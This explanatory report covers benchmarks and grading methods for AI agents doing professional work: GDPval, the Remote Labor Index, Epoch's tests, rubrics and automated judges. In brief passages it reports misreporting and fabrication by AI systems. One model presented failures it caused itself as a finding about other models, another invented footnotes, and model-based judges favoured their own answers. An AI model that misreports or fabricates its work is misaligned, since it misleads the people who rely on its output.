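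| Model | Ready-made tools | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 69.4% |

GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 points higher with a shell than with ready-made tools, and Opus 4.8 with a shell scored another 2.3 points higher. If an evaluator had published only GPT-5.5's score with ready-made tools and, later, Opus 4.8's score with a shell, readers might have credited the 24.1-point rise to Opus 4.8.

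Changing the model first gives a slightly different split, in which the model change lowers the score by 0.4 points and the shell raises it by 24.5. The two splits differ because Opus 4.8 benefits more from the shell than the other model does. If the difference were larger, no single number could describe the effect of the conditions.

The APEX-Agents scores can be separated more roughly by comparing one model's results on both versions. The best score at launch was 24.0%, and Claude Opus 5 later led the original version with 43.5%, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. The same model scored 65.8% on version 1.1, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The highest score on that version in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* is 82.4%, by Gemini 4 Argon.

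Of the 58.4-point rise, 22.3 points came from moving Opus 5 to the new version, and the other 36.1 came from differences between models on the same version. The 22.3 points can't be attributed to tools or files alone, because version 1.1 also halved the number of tasks to 240 and changed the judge. Some of the 36.1 points may also reflect other settings, such as how much the models reasoned before answering. Attributing the whole rise from 24.0% to 82.4% to better models overstates their progress.

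Evaluators can also vary a limit to check whether it is holding a model back. Wei and colleagues recorded scores after different numbers of turns, and GPT-6 Astra reached a partial-credit score of 40 within 16 turns, while Kimi-K2.5 needed 42. A 20-turn limit would make Kimi-K2.5 look much worse than it does with more turns. If raising the limit no longer changes the score, evaluators can be more confident that the score reflects the model's ability rather than the limit.

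Evaluators have to choose between using one scaffold for every model and using the best available scaffold for each. Mercor runs every model in Claude Code for RedlineBench, a test of contract negotiation, although the test's creators used different scaffolds for different models. A common scaffold makes conditions nominally equal, but it may favor the models of the company that built it. Using the best scaffold for each model is closer to what a customer would do, so it is usually the more useful comparison for someone choosing a product.

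## Comparing AI output with a professional's work

A program can check an exam answer against a key, but the standard for a market report or an animation depends on whom it has to satisfy. GDPval's graders compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. Epoch AI tests models on its own work and holds them to the same standard as its staff.

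These standards can produce very different results. GPT-5.5's work matched or beat the professional's in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, but only 6.3% of its Remote Labor Index projects reached the client's standard. Some of that gap surely comes from differences in the tasks, because GDPval consists largely of office documents and most of the index's projects are multimedia work. But the choice of standard can also matter, because a report can be better than a colleague's and still need rewriting before anyone sends it to a client.

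### Another professional's deliverable

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional professionals to grade work on the 220 public GDPval tasks. A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and its files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

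The blinding was only partial because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with strong opinions about AI could therefore have recognized a model's work and let those opinions affect the ranking.

When GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. The headline of Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) overstated this result, since graders preferred the professional's work in 52.4% of comparisons. By February 2026, the best rate was roughly 74%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI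 had reported no GDPval result for its later model, GPT-6 Astra.

A model with a high overall rate can still be weak on some tasks. The Decoder (2025) noted that Opus 4.1 was still far behind the professionals on plain-text tasks. Its strength was appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Graders most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok because it didn't follow the instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently failed to produce a promised file. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. Its win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers added a prompt telling it to check its work carefully.

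These losses count equally, whether the fault is an ugly slide or a wrong calculation, so a firm that wants to know how risky a model's mistakes are would have to read the graders' explanations.

Ties also make the win-or-tie rate easy to misread. The model gets credit for every tie, so when there are ties it must score above 50% to equal the professionals, though many readers take 50% as the point of equality. If graders prefer the AI's work in 40% of comparisons, prefer the professional's in 50%, and call the other 10% a tie, the AI scores 50% even though the professional wins more often. Two equally good workers who tie 10% of the time would each score 55%.

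### How much time the model could save

Patwardhan and colleagues also modelled what would happen if professionals tried AI before doing a task themselves. In the simplest case, the professional runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − acceptance rate) × human time

A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours. If the model's own time is negligible, and the professional spends one hour reviewing each result and redoes the half they reject, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours per task. That saves 2.5 hours on average, though any single task takes the professional either one hour or eight.

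| Acceptance rate | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 hours | −0.3 hours |
| 50% | 4.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 85% | 2.05 hours | 4.95 hours |

With these numbers, AI saves time only if the professional accepts more than one result in seven (about 14%). Below that rate, reviewing bad work takes more time than the accepted work saves.

The researchers also considered letting the model try again after a failure. Whether this saves time depends on whether the model's failures are random or systematic. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, a second attempt reduces the expected time to 3.25 hours (1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 7). But if the model always fails the same half of the tasks, the second attempt only adds another review, and the expected time rises to 5 hours.

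GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% doesn't measure how often graders would accept its work, so the estimate of about two hours per task that comes from using it as the acceptance rate is unreliable. A grader can prefer the AI's memo to a weak human one and still find it unusable, or prefer an excellent human memo to an AI memo that would have been good enough. To find the acceptance rate, evaluators would have to ask graders whether they would use the work.

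The formula also leaves out the time needed to write the request, which GDPval provides ready-made, and the consequences of mistakes that the reviewer misses. Suppose the professional accepts half the results, and one accepted result in twenty contains an error that later takes 20 hours to fix. That adds half an hour to the average task (0.5 × 0.05 × 20). In work where mistakes have much more serious consequences, such as medicine or litigation, this term could easily cancel the savings.

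### What a paying client would accept

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from Scale Labs (part of the data company Scale AI), uses projects that clients have already bought. Its builders collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The builders left out work that requires talking to the client or whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large projects raise the averages to about 29 hours and $600. Scale Labs runs the human grading.

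Three evaluators each open the client's brief, the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's deliverable, then independently decide whether the AI's work fails, meets or exceeds the standard. The majority decision is final. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which deliverable is the reference.

The AI's work must satisfy the brief "at least as well as the reference", so that a reasonable client would accept it. These are two different conditions, because many clients would accept a logo slightly worse than the freelancer's, especially for a much lower price. An evaluator who takes the comparison with the reference literally would fail that logo, so the automation rate may understate how much AI work clients would accept.

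In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of its emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of the new design in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety found Claude Fable 5's ring much better than earlier models' attempts, but still unprofessional because its prongs (the small claws that hold the stone) were crudely rounded.

Another project requires a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the underlying 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might not have noticed the problem until the builders needed measurements.

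When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scale Labs classified the failures, some of which had more than one cause. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the failures, missing or incomplete work affected 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files affected 17.6%. In 14.8%, the files contradicted one another, such as when a house changed shape between two views. Most of the successes were in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

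The best score rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. In the next round of results, the models had better working conditions than the first models did. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. A copy of the announcement on Human Progress's website lists Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. The Scale Labs leaderboard lists no higher score.

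The automation rate provides little information about models that fail nearly everything, so the index also includes an Elo score, based on the chess rating system. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables and decide which is closer to completing the project and which is better overall. The human deliverables have a fixed rating of 1,000. The models' ratings rose steadily even while the automation rate was close to zero. This is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't mean that a client could use the work.

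In the index's measure of cost savings, a failed project saves nothing. By the logic of the GDPval formula, a failed project should count as a loss, because someone has to open the files and discover that they are unusable.

### Longer projects were no harder

Evaluators of coding agents often use a "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a person and still be reliably completed by the model. This assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. To test this assumption, the Center for AI Safety grouped projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long the freelancer had worked on them. Success rates did not fall for longer projects, and if anything rose slightly.

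It is plausible that the time a task takes a person only weakly predicts how well a model does it. A skilled musician can transcribe a short recording fairly quickly, but current models can't do it well. Yet models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours. Mertens and colleagues also found only a modest effect of task length in their much larger sample of written work.

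Still, the evidence is thin because so few projects succeeded. If the 240 projects fell into four equal groups of 60, a 16% success rate in one group would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, which could easily hide a moderate decline in success rate with project length.

If the pattern holds, AI saves time mainly on long projects. In the GDPval formula, the time saved is the acceptance rate times the human time, minus the time spent running the model and reviewing its output. At 15.8% acceptance and one hour of review, a seven-hour project saves about six minutes, while a 29-hour project saves about 3.6 hours. Reviewing a longer project would probably take more than an hour, though, so the real difference is likely smaller.

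### Margins of error

Scale Labs publishes the automation rate without a confidence interval, but it is easy to estimate one. For a share p of n independent projects, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Fable 5:

1.96 × √(0.158 × 0.842 / 240) ≈ 0.046

The margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points either way, so Fable 5's rate on a new set of similar projects could plausibly be from 11% to 20%.

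Scale Labs writes that scores use only the 230 private projects, but the published figures fit 240 better. Opus 4.8's score of 8.33% is 20 out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives that percentage. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because the margin would be 4.7 points with 230 projects.

The rise from six successful projects to 38 is far too large to be chance. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 (38 projects against 20) is probably not chance either, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. Further down the leaderboard, several models' ranks depend on a single project.

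GDPval's margin of error is harder to calculate because its comparisons aren't independent. Nine comparisons on the same task share a request and a human deliverable, so they contain less information than nine comparisons on separate tasks. For Opus 4.1's 47.6%, the true margin lies somewhere between 2.2 points, which treats all 1,980 comparisons as independent, and 6.6 points, which counts only the 220 tasks. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 82.3%, but this gap alone doesn't show that the Pro version is worse at office work.

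These margins of error account only for chance in which tasks were sampled, not for unrepresentative tasks, poor working conditions or grading mistakes.

### Agreement between graders

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on the automation rate, while Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between GDPval's experts. Raw agreement is a poor guide to graders' reliability when nearly all the work fails, as it does on the index, so the gap doesn't show that the index's graders are much more reliable.

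Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random, without looking at the work, would agree on 95.1% of projects, slightly more than the index's evaluators did. They would both pass a project 0.0625% of the time and both fail it 95.06% of the time. In general, if each evaluator passes a share p of projects, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)².

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

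κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The same 94.4% can mean very different things, depending on how much work each grader passes:

| Share each grader passes | Chance agreement | Kappa at 94.4% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95.1% | −0.15 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.79 |

The right row depends on whose work the evaluators were grading. Scale Labs doesn't say how many projects or which agents the 94.4% covers, and it links the figure to a majority vote of three without explaining the calculation. The figure is impressive if it comes from a sample with many successes, but only modest evidence of reliability if it comes from the weak agents at launch. The evaluators were almost certainly not guessing, since failures such as an empty video file are easy to recognize. It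 is less clear whether they agree about work that is nearly good enough.

If 94.4% agreement meant that two evaluators disagreed on 5.6% of 240 projects, that would be about 13 projects, more than twice the six that the best agent completed at launch. The most useful figure to publish would be how often evaluators agree on projects that at least one of them passed.

Wrong approvals matter most when success is rare. If each evaluator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. But if only 2.5% of the work is truly acceptable, the remaining 2.8% error rate would produce slightly more false passes than real ones. The reported scores were so low that the true error rate must have been lower than in this example.

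GDPval's 71% agreement comes from a very different mix of results. If graders pick each of the two deliverables about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and 71% gives a kappa of 0.42. That suggests moderate agreement, with real differences in taste. It could be better or worse than the index's agreement. This figure shouldn't be applied to the latest models. When one side wins 85% of the time, two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 74% of comparisons, so OpenAI would have to measure agreement again.

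### What an employer requires of staff

An employer can judge work by a stricter and more specific standard than an outside grader, because it knows what it would publish or send to a client. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to hand over three of his own tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code made a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's.
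- **Writing an article.** Claude Opus 4.5 received two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. Its draft still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.
- **Moving an article from Google Docs to two websites.** ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of them, but invented the footnotes.

By October, Epoch had turned this into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Six models each received their own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new employee. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

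Epoch graded the models' work by hand, using rubrics based on what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Epoch would have rejected the models' work or sent it back on every task, so a score of 65% does not mean they are nearly two-thirds of the way to automation. Models can score this high and still fail partly because they tend to earn the easier points. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

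A single mistake can also undo much of the work around it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The clear write-up and working code can earn credit under a rubric, but the conclusion is wrong and Epoch could not publish it.

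Other failures were matters of judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 had become good enough at them.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round of evaluations of six recent models. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

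Failed work can still be useful. The GDPval formula assumes that the professional starts again after rejecting a result, but people often repair it instead. Suppose a task takes seven hours by hand and review takes one. If every result needs repairs but these take 40% of the original time, the total is 3.8 hours (1 + 0.4 × 7), less than the 4.5 hours in the earlier example. If the professional has to start again, as Ho did with his article, the total is eight hours, one more than doing the task by hand. Repair time may therefore be more useful to an employer than the share of the rubric that the model met.

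Epoch's test is limited because it covers only eleven tasks from one research organisation, whose staff know AI models unusually well. The average is also imprecise with so few tasks. If scores on individual tasks typically varied by 25 points around the average, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 points either way. But the test is strong evidence about whether Epoch can stop doing these tasks itself, which is the question it cares about most.

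### Who the human baseline should be

The best human baseline is usually the person who would do the work if AI didn't. For a small business that buys its animations on Upwork, this is a freelancer with a price and track record similar to those it usually hires. For a bank deciding whether to hire another junior analyst, it is a junior analyst. Comparing the AI's work with a partner's would be misleading.

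Many of GDPval's professionals are well above the level of an average worker. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Matching such people is more impressive than matching an average worker, but a model that loses to them may still be better than the person a firm would hire.

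The Remote Labor Index has a similar bias. It includes only complete projects of professional quality, so the freelancers' success rate is 100% by construction. Clients who hire a freelancer have no such guarantee. If one freelancer in ten delivered unusable work, the fair comparison for a client would be the AI's 15.8% against the freelancers' 90%.

Even 90% may be too high a pass rate to expect when work must be at least as good as the reference. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did every project and tied with the first on 10% of them, the second would pass only 55%. The obvious remedy is to grade a second professional's work the same way, without telling graders whose work is whose. In APEX-Agents, new experts redid some of the tasks, which was a step in this direction.

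The AI and the professionals should work under the same conditions too. Epoch's models had one attempt without help, but new employees can ask questions and hand in a draft. Ho admitted that judging Claude's first draft was a bit unfair, since he usually gets plenty of comments on his own drafts. Evaluators should also record whether the professionals used AI. A baseline from unaided workers shows how AI compares with them, but finding out whether a person still adds anything requires a baseline from workers who use AI.

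Using several people per task would make the baseline depend less on one person's good or bad day, but it would take a lot of professionals' time. Having three more professionals do each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, at seven hours each, would take 4,620 hours, not counting grading. A random sample of 50 tasks would take 1,050 hours and give a rough idea of how often one professional's work matches another's.

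## Grading with rubrics and automated judges

GDPval has experts compare whole deliverables, which is slow. With a rubric, experts decide in advance what a good deliverable must contain. Another person or an automated judge can then check each deliverable against these criteria, so most of the expert effort goes into writing them.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three levels of detail in rubrics. A holistic rubric produces one overall grade. An analytic rubric produces separate grades for qualities such as accuracy and style. An atomic rubric lists statements that are each either true or false of the deliverable. Most of the tests in this section use atomic rubrics.

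### Writing the criteria

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents 130 healthcare and finance tasks from the data company Surge AI. In one task, an investment fund's administrator is about to send a new client its first reports and wants to know if anything in the files should stop the reports from going out. One share price was in South African cents, but someone entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million.

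To write the rubric, an expert lists what a competent reviewer would find, conclude and recommend. One criterion requires the memo to say that the holding is overstated by about $25.7 million, and accepts anything from $25.5 million to $25.9 million. Two graders could easily disagree about a vaguer criterion, such as "analyses the prices well". The rubric also rules out near misses. The memo must recommend holding back the reports until someone corrects the price, and a hold that lasts only until someone confirms the currency unit doesn't count.

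In *Xpertbench* (2026), from the technology company ByteDance, a model drafts criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer, and an expert then develops them into a full rubric. Each criterion must cover a single requirement, be clearly true or false, and name the specific content it looks for. The expert labels it essential, important or optional, and weights it from 1 to 10. A second expert in the same field reviews every criterion and weight, and returns faulty ones for revision. Senior experts also spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

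A second review of rubric criteria catches many problems. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists wrote 15 to 60 criteria per task and justified each one. Although the specialists had passed a test of their expertise, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

A rubric can also split a task too finely. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *FinProBench* that reducing a complex financial task to single facts can produce over 1,000 criteria; their own rubrics have 38 to 49. They also try to avoid overlapping criteria, which would give credit twice for the same thing. Some of their criteria give credit for a result only if it is consistent with the steps that led to it.

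Rubrics can penalise harmful errors in two ways. DAYJOB uses prohibitions, which a deliverable satisfies by avoiding a specific mistake, such as inventing results for medical tests that nobody performed. Prohibitions make up 16% of its healthcare criteria and 8% of its finance criteria. FinProBench instead gives serious errors negative weights. If a test gives partial credit, a blank page could earn about 16% on a typical DAYJOB healthcare rubric because it avoids every mistake, but nothing under negative weights.

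### Marking a short memo

The usual scoring formula, with negative weights included, is:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of the deliverable) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose an agent writes this memo about the fund reports:

> The reports should wait until Bloomberg confirms the unit of the Nerovexa price. The price is in cents, but our system treats it as rand, which overstates the position by about $25.7 million. The Dravena price is also wrong. Staff typed in the share prices by hand because nobody had assigned a price schedule to this portfolio, which is a weakness in our controls.

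The memo and the weights below are illustrative, but the six criteria are based on ones in the real rubric, which has 20.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the memo? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies that the Nerovexa price is in cents | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Puts the overstatement at about $25.7 million | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Holds the reports until someone corrects the price | 3 | No | 0 |
| Notices that a Saudi government bond has a price from the wrong source | 1 | No | 0 |
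| Treats manual price entry as a control weakness | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Calls the correct Dravena price wrong | −2 | Yes | −2 |

The positive weights add up to 10 and the memo earns 4 points, so it scores 40%. Without the penalty, it would score 60%. DAYJOB counts all criteria equally and treats the last one as a prohibition, so the memo would meet three of six, or 50%, and would fail if a pass required every criterion.

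None of these partial scores reflects how dangerous the memo is. An administrator who followed it could send reports that still contain a $25.7 million error to the client.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

Some tests, including DAYJOB and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, pass a deliverable only if it meets every criterion. As Harvey's 57-criterion memo illustrated, long rubrics make this hard: with an independent chance p of meeting each of n criteria, the chance of meeting them all is pⁿ. For 62 criteria, which is close to DAYJOB's average, the results are:

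| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 62 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 4% |
| 98% | 29% |
| 99% | 54% |
| 99.5% | 73% |

A model that improves from 95% to 99% gains only four points of partial credit, but it passes about 13 times as many tasks. A sudden jump in an all-or-nothing score can therefore come from small, steady improvements.

A deliverable's faults tend to occur together. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on DAYJOB, met every criterion in 24.7% of its healthcare attempts. If its misses were independent, it would have missed at most one criterion in about 60% of attempts, assuming a typical rubric of 47 or 48 criteria. The actual figure was 37.8%, so failed attempts tend to have several faults. Some tasks are probably much harder than others. One error may also cause several faults, since Finley and colleagues found agents carrying one wrong input through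 an otherwise consistent analysis.

A common compromise is to pass any deliverable that meets a high enough share of the criteria. With a 90% threshold, Opus 5.5's pass rate rises to 62.4% in healthcare, and from 23.9% to 58.3% in finance. A threshold lets a deliverable pass despite trivial slips or badly written criteria. But if the criteria are unweighted, a deliverable with a decisive mistake can pass just as easily. For example, a fund memo whose only mistake is when to release the reports meets 19 of the 20 criteria, so it passes at a 95% threshold.

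Surge AI reports results on its tax test, DAYJOB: Tax, using a 95% threshold. The test has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, and covers individual returns, partnerships, estates and international tax. Agents have to investigate the client's records and find issues the client may have overlooked. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts.

This score is low even though the rule is fairly lenient. Lowering the requirement from 100% to 95% multiplied the top five models' pass rates by an average of 2.7 in the healthcare test and 1.8 in the finance test. If the tax test behaves similarly, Sonnet 5.5 would meet the 100% requirement in only about 4% to 6% of attempts.

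However, the 10.8% pass rate doesn't measure how close the failed attempts came to passing. A failed attempt might have met 94% of the criteria and need ten minutes of correction, or it might have met 30% and be useless. An accountant deciding whether to use the model for first drafts would need the distribution of partial scores as well as the pass rate.

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) combines weights with a stricter rule for the most important criteria. Its 193 private questions are mostly about corporate tax. Each check has a weight from 1 to 3. Experts mark about 40% of the checks as must-pass, including ones for identifying the controlling section of the tax code, and an answer that fails any of these scores zero. Citations that don't lead to a real, authoritative document can also cut the score by up to 30%.

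Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 77.64%, but it satisfied every check on only 49.22% of questions. The all-or-nothing measure also changed the ranking, with GPT-5.5 falling below Gemini 3.7 Flash because it more often missed a single check.

Must-pass checks are a sensible way to prevent good formatting from making up for a wrong answer, but they let a single criterion heavily affect the score. On one public question about state tax credits, 12 of the 18 models scored zero, and 11 of those failed the same check. That check concerned a partner who receives credits from more than one business, a situation the question never mentioned. A second expert's review is especially valuable for checks like this.

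Another test, *EverydayBench* (2026), requires a run to score at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every part of the rubric to pass. Only 32.30% of 1,771 runs passed, although average quality scores were high.

Professionals don't get full marks either. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had a panel of AI judges score real financial documents that practitioners had written. The documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, compared with about 70 for the AI systems. An all-or-nothing pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without a human baseline on the same rubric. If professionals met every criterion only 40% of the time, a model's 25% would look much more impressive.

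### Criteria written by experts and by models

ProfBench provides good evidence that experts can apply atomic criteria consistently. It has 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, with about 31 criteria each. In one task, the model writes an investment memo about how a vaccine programme raised money on capital markets. One criterion is whether the memo states that breaching the programme's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

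Thirty-eight specialists wrote the tasks and rubrics without AI help, spending 10 to 20 hours on each task. They then marked answers from three models, producing 7,347 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Two more experts marked 1,127 of these again. Their kappa was 0.912, far above the roughly 0.42 for GDPval's experts choosing between two deliverables. Experts can agree much more easily on whether a memo mentions a rating risk than on which of two memos is better. However, they can agree that a memo meets a criterion even if the criterion is unimportant.

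The best model in the 2025 study, GPT-5, scored 65.9%. The scoring gives partial credit and weights rubric items from 1 (additional) to 4 (critical). GPT-5 did best in consulting (80.0%) and worst in physics (49.3%). Current models would probably do considerably better.

Each task takes many hours of expert time, so it is tempting to have a model write the rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) tests how well model-written rubrics work. *Rubricon* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,147 pairs of AI answers, with the better answer in each pair chosen by a person. A good rubric should give that answer the higher score.

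Model-written rubrics did much worse than expert-written ones, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite the gap as 27%. The best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the criteria that people had written, even though it started from general criteria chosen by humans. *RubricBench* identifies the quality of the criteria as the main bottleneck in this kind of grading.

In one example, the request wasn't fully feasible. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this, while the model's rubric checked for details such as particular software libraries. With the model's rubric, the judge accepted an answer that misleadingly appeared complete and rejected an honest one with working code. A better judge would not have helped, because the error came from the criteria.

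Model-written criteria can also favour the model that wrote them. Wang, Jung and colleagues point to DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini then scored more than 97% on all four of the benchmark's measures, by far the best result.

FinProBench reduces this problem by basing criteria on real documents. A model analyses at least 20 documents written by people in the same role and keeps the features that appear in at least 60% of them. This can reveal standards that clients never spell out, such as including a section on risks in a broker's research report.

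Criteria written from the prompt alone did almost as well as this method in 30 conventional financial roles (89.2% against 90.7%), but much worse in 27 more specialised roles (78.0% against 99.1%). The method is promising, but AI judges did much of the checking, so it is less clear that experts would choose the same criteria. Some common features of professional documents are also just habits.

### Instructions for an automated judge

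An automated judge needs at least the deliverable and the criteria. ProfBench gives the judge an answer and one criterion at a time, without the original task, and the judge replies yes or no. The recommended judge costs only about $0.70 to run on half of the dataset. This method works only if each criterion makes sense by itself.

DAYJOB's judge is an agent because its deliverables include spreadsheets and documents. It runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and works in the same computer environment as the agent it is grading. It receives the request, the names of the input files and the whole rubric, and has at least 40 minutes. For each criterion, its instructions are to:

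- open the delivered files and cite the content behind the verdict
- recalculate values instead of trusting a formula
- look at how the finished document appears on the page
- ignore the agent's own claims about what a file contains

A judge can also learn from a graded example. *Xpertbench* gives the judge another model's answer to the same task, along with an expert's verdict and reasoning for each criterion. This worked better than using the rubric alone. The judge's agreements with experts exceeded its disagreements by 52 percentage points, which is 76% agreement if every comparison counts as one or the other. However, the method requires experts to mark an answer for every task, and they had done so for only 245 of the 1,346.

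### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of prompting a judge. Their study for RAND, a research organisation, used these methods:

1. Single rubric: the judge receives the full rubric and gives a score in one step.
2. Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
3. List of items: the judge checks each item separately, and a program adds up the results.
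4. Criteria decomposition: a model breaks a general rubric into smaller weighted criteria.
5. Prompt optimisation: software called DSPy repeatedly adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The researchers tested these methods on school essays, answers to biology questions, records of agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. Experts had already graded all of these. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error, which is the gap between its score and the experts' as a percentage of the scale.

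| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List of items | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The simplest method was best or nearly best everywhere. The more elaborate methods sometimes did about as well, but when they failed, they did much worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that prompt optimisation fitted the prompts to quirks of the artificial examples. Checking items separately did seem to help weaker models with biology, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

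RAND also reports that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. This is little evidence of the method's effect, because the baselines were weaker models using the same kind of prompt. The comparison within GPT-4.1 is better evidence.

The same judge was slightly more accurate than three non-experts on the essays, and about as accurate as three others on biology, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But all five models in the study are now old, and none used extended reasoning. School essays are also very different from a set of accounts or a 3D model, so an evaluator should still test a judge on the kind of work it will grade.

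### Checking a judge against experts

GDPval's automated grader chooses between the AI's deliverable and the professional's, as the human graders do. Patwardhan and colleagues score each choice as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if it prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = 1 − |human score − automated score|

If one grader calls a comparison a tie and another calls it a win, that counts as 50% agreement. On average, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

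The five-point gap between experts and the automated grader is larger than it looks, because chance alone would produce 50%. Experts are about 21 points above that level and the grader is about 16, roughly three-quarters as much. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks that the grader couldn't handle, for reasons such as needing web access or software other than Python.

More seriously, the grader, which is based on GPT-5, was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models, whose results OpenAI would most want to know. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own answers, and still recommend human graders.

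ProfBench measures how much a judge favours some models over others. For each of three models, Wang, Jung and colleagues subtract the experts' average score from the judge's, then compare the largest and smallest differences. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, o3 scored 14.5 points below the experts' average and Grok 4 scored 0.7 points below it, so two equally good models could appear almost 14 points apart. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, all three models scored 2 to 3 points too high, which hardly affects a comparison between them.

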